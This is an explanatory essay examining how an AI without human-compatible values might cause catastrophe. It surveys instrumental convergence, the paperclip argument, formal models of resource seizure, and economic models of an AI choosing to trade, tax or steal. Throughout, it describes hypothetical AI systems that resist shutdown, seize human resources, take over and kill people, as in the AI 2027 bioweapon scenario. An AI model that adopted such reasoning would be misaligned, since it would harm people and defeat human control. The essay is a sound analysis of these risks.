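# How advanced AI without human-compatible values could cause catastrophe: the proposed paths and how precise they are

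## What an account of AI catastrophe has to explain

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's future prospects. One concern is that if people build an AI system far more capable than they are, with aims that do not fit human needs, everyone could die or humans could permanently lose control over their future. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is and are often vague about how it would happen.

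In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

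Most of the public first heard the claim in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, wrote that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, and that most people could then die. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence by then.

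Hubinger gave odds of extinction, while Christiano described a loss of control that might or might not kill people. Coxon did not explain how a catastrophe would happen either. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote in a post. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quoted the post alongside a cybersecurity researcher who finds the arguments "sci-fi". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls most of the scenarios preposterous, beginning with the thought experiment of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

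### Values that fit human needs, and three ways to lack them

Human-compatible values are goals that, if a very capable system pursued them, would leave humans alive, provided for and able to direct their own affairs. Because this definition concerns results, a system could have such values without sharing human tastes or feeling anything for people.

A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, which is not the same as lacking human-compatible values. A system that secretly prefers elegant proofs to the useful ones its users requested is misaligned but probably harmless. One that faithfully serves an aspiring dictator has the goals its user intended, but those goals are not human-compatible.

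An AI does not have to be hostile or conscious to cause catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues this at length. A hostile system, the kind films depict, treats harm to humans as an end in itself, while an indifferent one gives human welfare no weight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once described an AI that does not much care about people and wipes them out while pursuing something else (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Whether indifference would lead to that outcome depends on a further argument about resources.

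It is harder to picture how slightly wrong goals could cause catastrophe. Suppose developers train a system to keep patients healthy, but it comes to value good readings on medical charts instead. While it can only recommend treatments, its recommendations nearly always match the doctors' own. If it had the power to produce whatever readings it liked, it might keep patients sedated in sealed rooms. People would still matter to the system in a sense, but they would not control their own lives.

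Researchers disagree about how much error of this kind humans could survive. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with thoroughly alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. That standard is easier to meet than a perfect match of values. But those situations include ones in which the AI has a real chance of seizing power, and developers cannot safely create one as a test. Good behaviour in current systems is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

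### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that would count as existential. Human extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means humanity has permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means humans have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it.

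None of these has to bring the others with it:

- An engineered disease could kill everyone within a month, with governments and power stations working until their last staff died. Extinction would then come without any earlier collapse or period of rule by machines. (The dead have no influence either, so "disempowerment" is most useful as a word for what happens to survivors.)
- A war could destroy industry and the knowledge needed to rebuild it, and leave farming villages on a few islands. The villagers would be alive and would run their own affairs, within very narrow limits.
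- Eight billion people could live in comfort while AI systems ran every firm, court and army, and no vote or protest could change what those systems did.

Evidence for a disaster is therefore not yet evidence for any particular final outcome. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. A claim that the damage would be permanent also needs separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't show that it never will.

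They express the gap between disaster and endpoint as a sum of probabilities. Let *C* be an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs, and *Q* the probability that humanity avoids all three given that *C* has happened. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, an invented figure, the first term is 2% when *Q* is 90% and 18% when *Q* is 10%. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore differ ninefold on the chance that it leads to an existential outcome. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, for instance through a slow transfer of authority to AI systems.

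Most published estimates combine extinction and disempowerment in a single probability. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey gave at least 10%. Someone who has universal death in mind and someone who has comfortable powerlessness in mind can both answer 10% to the combined question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same combined question, so its headline number has the same ambiguity.

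Individual experts' estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that "doom" does not mean the same thing in all of them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure of 10–20% the press often repeats, told CNN that anyone producing such a number is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The estimates show that many informed people take the risk seriously, but they give almost no information about how a catastrophe would happen.

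### Instrumental goals, and what it means to control a resource

An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with something else. A system that aims only to prove theorems doesn't value computers for their own sake, but it will prove more theorems with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. Energy, money, computing power and continued operation help with so many aims that systems with very different final goals might all seek them. Whether they are worth seeking depends on the system and the constraints around it. Sienicki and Sienicki deny that every capable AI must pursue power or resist intervention. A system with a small task due this afternoon and no concern for anything later would gain little from a second data centre.

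When an AI system acquires resources, what humans lose depends on whether they owned those resources, controlled them or received income from them. Owning a resource means holding a title to it that courts and police will enforce. Controlling it means deciding how it is used and being able to enforce that decision. A person can also receive income from a resource without owning or controlling it. For example, a retired teacher's pension fund may hold shares in a power company. The teacher gets a monthly payment, the fund has title to the shares, and the company's managers decide when the turbines run. Ownership normally protects income and gives some control, because owners can sue, sell their shares or vote the managers out. If AI systems ran the company, the fund and the court, the teacher's payments might continue for years, but only as long as those systems kept making them.

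Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more generally, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, losing control of an AI system is different from losing the ability to shape the world. Writers often assume that the first leads to the second without describing how. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, for example, nobody would control it. Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular, so a government may keep it while most citizens lose it.

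The philosopher Adam Bales has described three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Incapacitation undermines people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement leaves AI systems with the key role in deciding humanity's future. The well-fed population in the earlier example is at least disenfranchised, even if nobody ever gives it an order.

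### Seven questions

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own support, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Anyone proposing a complete path from unsuitable goals to lasting catastrophe has to answer seven questions.

1. What does the system want? An indifferent system might ignore people who were neither useful nor in its way. A hostile one would go looking for them.
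2. What can it do? Brilliance at mathematics is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider how freely the system acts, which tools and accounts it has access to, how long it can keep going and how well it plans against opposition.
3. How does it gain resources? It might steal them, earn them, talk people out of them, or simply accept what people hand over.
4. How do humans lose them? An economy can grow, so an AI system's gain need not be a human loss. Something has to turn the one into the other.
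5. Why do humans fail to stop it? They may not notice in time, or may notice and disagree about what they are seeing. They may also depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.
6. Do people die, and from what? For extinction the cause of death has to reach everybody, including people in remote settlements and people in hiding.
7. Why is the result permanent? Survivors might regroup, rebuild or take back authority, and a full account explains why they never can.

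Much of the public debate in autumn 2026 concerned the second question. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. Klainerman accepts many of AI's recent mathematical results but denies they demonstrate that AI can invent new theories or keep improving itself without human help.

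Alexander has the stronger argument about raw ability. He can point to an internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's remark about experiment still has some force against plans to kill or subdue everyone, which are hard to rehearse and may have to work the first time. Klainerman's doubts apply only to paths that depend on self-improvement. Less capable systems can also escape effective control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to critical decisions. Even if an AI surpassed humans at everything, the other six questions would remain open.

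### Arguments, models and scenarios

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents a general argument for AI catastrophe. It sets out the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in extinction. The paper argues that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe. If the premises hold, the danger does not depend on which company builds the system or which weapon it uses, so ruling out one weapon does not refute the argument. However, a reader can accept every premise and still not know how people would die or what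 to watch for beforehand.

A formal model consists of assumptions written as quantities and the conclusions derived from them. It can establish the exact conditions under which, for example, an AI system would do better by trading with humans than by robbing them, but not whether the real world meets those conditions. Writing an idea in symbols is not enough to make it a model. Sienicki and Sienicki define the "capability–control gap" as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) is the consequential abilities of AI systems at time *t* and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) is society's capacity to restrain them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The formula helps organise questions but does not produce predictions.

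A scenario is a path told as a particular sequence of events. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage. An author who gives this much detail has answered the sixth question, and critics can check the answer against what they know about diseases and drones. A good scenario can show that the steps of a path fit together, but not that events will take that course, and each added detail makes the exact story less probable.

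Pinker's ridicule of the paperclip story therefore does not weaken MIRI's premises, and a gripping story does not support them. Coxon's difficulty conveying specific scenarios is weaker evidence against the danger than it first appears, because people can have good reason to expect a defeat without being able to predict how it will happen. But if nobody could produce even one scenario that survived expert scrutiny from beginning to end, that would be a reason to suspect that one of the premises relies on an unstated step that does not work.

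## The argument that an indifferent AI would take what humans need

An AI system that is indifferent to human welfare becomes dangerous only if it pursues some goal in the world and could get further by using things that people need. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early and influential case that almost every goal would push a capable system toward using such things. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve their own workings and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

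Omohundro's standard example is a robot that only plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk presenting the paper, he predicts that the robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off and to get more computing power, for the same reasons as a system that only proves theorems. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid stealing what it needs. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways such a system might obtain resources that others hold. The robot would choose among these only by the resources each would take and how likely each is to work.

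Omohundro uses a theorem from economics to explain why a machine would reason so single-mindedly. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. An agent whose choices fit no such function can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite itself will find and remove such weaknesses until it behaves much like the rational agent in economics textbooks.

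The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure of that step in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pointed out that an agent who expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example was that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

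### Paperclips and premises

Bostrom restated the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system is not necessarily kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

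*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the famous illustration of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. People die because they and their cities contain matter that could become paperclips or the machines that make them. The system makes no error of reasoning. The argument also doesn't depend on the goal being paperclips. Bostrom's later examples include calculating the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

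An obvious remedy is to give the system a modest target, such as 32 paperclips, but Bostrom argues that this could fail. A system that maximises expected utility could finish the 32 and then use more resources to check its count, again and again, with better instruments. Each check would add a little less confidence than the one before, but the system would never have a reason to stop as long as checking didn't reduce its utility and it had no better use for the resources. The argument needs both conditions. A system that stopped at 99% confidence, or that lost utility by using electricity, would behave quite differently.

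Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, combines the two theses with a claim about power. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) reconstructs the argument in numbered steps, and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists the claim about power as a premise of its own. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including goals that give human welfare no weight.
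2. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would probably have reason to keep acquiring them.
3. The first superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control, people included.
4. Human bodies contain useful atoms, and people depend on many other resources to stay alive.
5. The first superintelligence could therefore easily use up what people need, and humanity could become extinct.

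Premise 3 is a claim about ability, and nothing in the argument about resources supports it. A chess robot may have good reasons to take over a power station but no way of doing so. Bostrom himself sets out limits to premise 2. An agent without easy ways of gathering resources may find that the effort isn't worthwhile, and one that faces equally powerful rivals has strategic problems that he considers poorly understood. He also allows that an indifferent system calculating digits of pi might behave well for as long as that served its goal, but he writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

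### Inputs, rivals and a ruined habitat

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Those are separate reasons for an AI to harm people, and they lead to different predictions. Even if people were neither useful nor a threat to it, a system could still harm them by destroying the conditions they live in.

An indifferent AI might take what humans need because people and their surroundings could be useful as inputs. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that even though the Sun offers far more energy than Earth's living things, an AI could harvest both, and would only need to get more energy from the biosphere than it uses to harvest it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that the biosphere holds around 10⁸ joules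 of chemical energy per square metre of land, about ten times what sunlight delivers to the same area in a day.

Even if every square metre of the Earth's surface held 10⁸ joules, the Sun would emit the total, about 5 × 10²² joules, in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. That is a lot of energy by human standards but almost nothing to a civilisation that can use the whole Sun. Human bodies are an even smaller resource, with a combined mass of perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms on a planet of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. If competition for resources killed people, it would more likely do so by depriving them of farmland, water and power than by using their atoms. The competition would be greatest early on, while the AI still depended on Earth for everything.

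Humans might matter more as rivals. Soares argues that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that humans control the timing of this threat, which might push a young AI to act before it was ready. Disarming people would remove the danger without killing them, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that killing them might take fewer resources, just as executing a criminal takes fewer than jailing one.

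The researcher Carl Shulman disputed this in the comments under Soares's post, writing that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what keeps the person alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 8 × 10¹¹ watts, around 4% of the energy that humanity already uses. An AI that had securely won could supply that many times over. An AI still in a struggle might not have the guards, or might not trust them. The argument from rivalry is therefore strongest for a fairly weak AI during a conflict, and it weakens as the AI's lead grows.

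The destruction of the human habitat requires no motive concerning people at all. Nearly all the energy that an economy uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use doubled every year, the number of years it would need to catch up is

log₂(1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) = log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6,

or roughly 13 years. Earth would then have to shed twice as much heat as it does now. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet's radiating temperature would have to go up by a factor of 2<sup>1/4</sup>, about 1.19, from 255 to 303 kelvin. That is a warming of nearly 50 °C, before counting melted ice or extra water vapour. A little over three years earlier, with waste heat at a tenth of absorbed sunlight, the same calculation gives a warming of about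 6 °C. People might have very little time between noticing the problem and being unable to live with it.

The annual doubling is an assumption. If energy use instead grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, and the same increase would take about 440 years. The warming also depends on the energy coming from a source other than the sunlight Earth already absorbs, such as nuclear fusion or collectors in space that beam power down. An AI that moved its industry off the planet in time would avoid most of the warming.

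Soares also describes the opposite danger, that Earth would freeze if a system surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). In a comment under the same post, Paul Christiano considered climate damage from rapid industrialisation more plausible and much more important. Such damage would require only factories and an operator indifferent to the heat.

### A model with regions and resources

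Some writers reject the idea that powerful AI systems would compete with people. The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that such systems would leave humanity alone, and others expect the systems to gain more from trade than from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find the conditions under which these predictions would hold.

Their universe consists of *n* separate regions. Region *i* is in some state *s<sub>i</sub>*, and at each step a single agent acts on every region. To do so it allocates a set of resources *R<sub>i</sub>* to the region and picks an action *a<sub>i</sub>* from *A<sub>i</sub>*(*R<sub>i</sub>*), the actions that those resources make possible. The action changes the region's state and also determines which resources the agent gets back. Resources can include energy, matter or a technology that turns one thing into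 another. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up the scores of the regions,

*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U<sub>n</sub>*(*s<sub>n</sub>*),

and of all the plans open to it, it carries out one with the highest total.

Suppose humans live in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if *U<sub>h</sub>* has the same value whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no new resources. They call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if it yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels do when they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

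Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without any resources from outside them. Suppose a cheap lunch in *h* would supply what the agent needs to carry out some better plan *b* elsewhere, so that *U*(*b*) > *u*. The main theorem is that every optimal strategy then includes a non-null action in *h*. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from *h* scores at most *u* elsewhere and, by indifference, gains nothing inside *h*, so taking the resources and carrying out *b* beats it.

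A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the human region, up to a point. Let Δ*u<sub>h</sub>* be the difference between the best and worst scores that it could give to that region. The agent still takes resources from *h* if

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u<sub>h</sub>*.

Suppose the agent can score 100 without the human region's resources and 130 with them. An indifferent agent takes them. An agent that values the region's best fate 20 points above its worst also takes them. If the difference is 40 points, the theorem no longer applies, and what the agent does depends on the details.

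The Bit Universe is a toy version in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, with a weight for each region. With four cells in the human region, four 0s in its own region and no energy to start with, an agent that uses only its own cells can burn two and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the humans' four cells instead, it can flip all of its own and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the other regions hold enough 0s, an indifferent agent burns all of the human region's cells, or all but one.

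In this toy world, an agent that gives the human region some weight but does not share its inhabitants' values rebuilds the region to fit its own. It turns some cells there into 1s, burns others, and leaves at most one 0. If the inhabitants had cared about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would almost certainly lose it.

The general theorems don't imply that the agent would take everything or that people would die. A non-null action is any action that brings in new resources, including collecting a small rent or making a profitable purchase. The near-total destruction in the Bit Universe comes from its particular rules: burning cells is the only source of energy, the agent loses nothing by waiting, and nobody fights back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent in their model trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, but they expect this to stop being true once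 a machine is much more powerful than the whole human race.

The paper acknowledges other simplifications. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and the paper says the model cannot show when a system of limited ability would start to behave like this. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model represents its survival only crudely, and it includes other agents only as predictable parts of the environment. The mathematics isn't difficult, and the paper says the theorems will probably seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Still, the model answers Tipler by showing that abundant resources elsewhere give an indifferent maximiser no reason to leave the human region alone if taking that region's resources gains more than it uses up.

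### The price of sparing Earth

The same point has come up in a dispute about sunlight. At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light passes through an imaginary sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

With *R* at 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Some people who want AI development to speed up find numbers like this reassuring. They suggest that a superintelligence with the rest of the solar system available to it would hardly bother with Earth.

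Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 by comparing a superintelligence to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion. The same tiny share of that fortune is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need to want something that the payment achieved, and a superintelligence would likewise need some reason to leave a gap in its collectors for Earth's benefit. This is a good reply to the claim that size alone protects humanity, and it agrees with the theorem that any net gain is enough for an indifferent agent, one for which Δ*u<sub>h</sub>* is zero.

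But the theorem for partly caring agents also shows that very little concern for humans might change the result. If the human region adds only a billionth to what the agent can achieve, the condition for taking its resources fails once Δ*u<sub>h</sub>* exceeds that billionth. Christiano had made essentially this argument in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, a range that includes the sunlight figure. With so little to gain, he argued, even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. Shulman agreed with the comment "approximately in full".

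Christiano compares this with what people spend on things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and on the same scale Earth's share of sunlight would be about $45,000, roughly one person's salary. Most societies would spend far more than $100 on protecting nature, or on respecting gods their members doubt exist. Christiano expects AI systems' preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways they could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that built them. He wrote that he could understand putting the chance of such slight concern at 50%, but not at 10%.

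To spare humans, an AI would have to leave them sunlight and also keep the planet livable while its industry grew, which might mean expanding more slowly or moving factories into space sooner than it otherwise would. Christiano guesses that this would delay the AI by something like a month and take a minuscule share of its resources over the long run. The waste-heat calculation suggests why the delay matters so much to humans, since the climate would go from unpleasant to lethal in the last few years of a period of yearly doublings.

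Soares replied that his post was about a system that does not care at all, and acknowledged that this alone does not show everyone will die. The two men are closer on slight concern than the tone of their exchange suggests. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to satisfy that concern with an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who love nature might redesign it to their own taste. Horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like them, but their numbers fell dramatically, and their owners decide how they live. The Bit Universe agent that gives the human region some weight behaves in the same way.

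The 2024 forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* tried to move the debate forward and described it as unresolved. One commenter objected that a small amount of kindness inherited from humans is far too weak to rely on, since human characters range from Buddha to Stalin, and asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. Small concerns do give way under pressure, but the parent in that example has a child's life at stake, while Christiano's AI is deciding whether to give up a billionth of its wealth.

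So the dog example is strongest when sparing people would set an AI back a lot, and this is where Christiano expects the danger. If powerful AI systems were fighting each other, one that grew a few days faster could gain a much larger share of everything, and taking what humans need could decide who wins. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over because it had no gentler way to make them back down. Largely for such reasons, he put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%. He thought an AI might also take what humans need simply because it was indifferent to them, but he considered this less likely than the other routes.

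### Whether useful things get taken

Several philosophers object that the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom needs to show that taking resources would be the best available action, but shows only that having them would help with many goals. Almost anybody could do more with the contents of a bank vault, but almost nobody robs banks, because robbery is risky, there are easier ways to get money, and most people have values that rule it out. *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016) states the resource drive as a conditional: if you want to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more. This is sound advice only if the benefits of trying outweigh the drawbacks.

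In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the idea. He considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices this makes more likely. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. But he sees no reason to give better than even odds that it will seek to survive or acquire resources. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

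The obvious reply is that resources are useful over a series of decisions, when an agent improves its position now so that it can act later, and models of a single choice leave this out. Gallow's third bias, toward keeping options open, also partly supports Bostrom's argument, since money and energy are useful largely because they keep options open. The support is only partial because an agent can keep its options open in many ways that take nothing from anyone.

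Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that covers sequences of choices. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it with an example in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or shut down permanently. By the theorem's measure, the right-hand room gives the agent more power than the left-hand one, and either room gives it more than shutdown, which leaves it no further choices. An agent with any of a wide range of goals therefore tends to avoid shutdown. The step from there to harming others is less secure. The example has only one agent, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which value the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

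In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that this family of results, including that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, does not establish that AI systems are likely to seek power. Adam Bales disputes an earlier step, Omohundro's use of the expected-utility theorem. He argues that even if advanced systems will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that they will act as though they were maximising expected utility. If he is right, the maximiser in the formal model is one possible design among many, and developers might be able to choose another.

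Instead of a maximiser, which looks for the best possible plan, developers could, for example, build a system that accepts any plan above a certain standard. They would then have to keep it limited. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such a system might meet the standard by building a second system that pursues the goal with less restraint. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that pursues its goals less aggressively is not the most profitable kind, so even if one company were content with it, a competitor would build a more aggressive one. These arguments don't show that a maximiser is inevitable, but they are reasons to doubt that a limited system would stay limited by itself.

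Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He also assumes that an agent's goals are unknown, but he compares whole trees of future decisions instead of single acts. He defines a convergent instrumental goal as a kind of situation that an agent with random goals would probably choose to be in. He finds some truth in the claim that power is such a goal, but the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because it isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A chess robot might have to choose between a faster computer and a larger bank account, and the better choice depends on the rest of its plans.

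Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent has little need to compare partial advantages, since control over everything would serve almost any purpose. Premise 3 of Bostrom's argument already places the first superintelligence in this position. A less dominant system would have to consider the chance of losing a fight, the damage the fight would do to whatever it hoped to seize, and how much it could get by paying.

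## A model of when a powerful AI would trade, tax or steal

An AI strong enough to take whatever it wants from people might still gain more by letting them keep some of it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), works out when this would be true. Thompson accepts much of the pessimistic case, assuming that the AI wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In most versions of his model, no human institution can restrain it. He then asks what the AI would do if it chose the most profitable option, as economists have long asked about bandits and dictators.

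### Punishment and flight

The goal of Thompson's AI is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc for this, and humans own the zinc. It can trade for the zinc, paying the market price in money, work or computing power, or it can steal it.

In the first case humans can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from theft followed by punishment. It moves first, so it has to predict how humans will respond. If punishing the theft would leave humans better off than tolerating it, they will punish, so the AI trades. Otherwise it steals. Thompson adds that humans might reasonably tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. His game has only one round, though. An AI that could steal repeatedly,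 in amounts too small to be worth punishing, might end up with a great deal.

In the second case no government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. This gives the local AI a reason to "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals outright, they leave for good, so it has to choose between one large haul followed by years of low income and a moderate income that continues. If it cares enough about the future, it skims, and the competition between AIs creates what Thompson calls a "market for theft".

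How well this protects people depends on the neighbouring AIs. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. He also assumes that people can bring their means of production with them, but miners can't take a mine across a border. The AIs might also collude instead of competing, leaving people with nowhere to go.

### Taxing people who cannot leave

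Thompson's third case is about people in that position. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a firm hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because the ruler gets a share of whatever it produces. The AI can now tax people instead of skimming. It takes part of their output every year, gives nothing in return, and leaves them enough to keep producing.

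The comparison needs five quantities. Thompson's periods have no fixed length, but it is convenient to think of them as years.

- *S* is what the AI gets in the year it first steals everything.
- *s* is what it gets in each later year if it has stolen everything. Thompson expects this to be small, because people will have lost the means to produce much, or the incentive.
- *T* is what it gets each year by taxing.
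- *E* is what it gets each year by trading.
- δ is the AI's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It measures how much a gain next year is worth to the AI compared with the same gain now.

Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. The AI never trades, because taxing gets it zinc without having to pay. If it taxes for ever, the total value to it is

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ).

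If it steals, the total is

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

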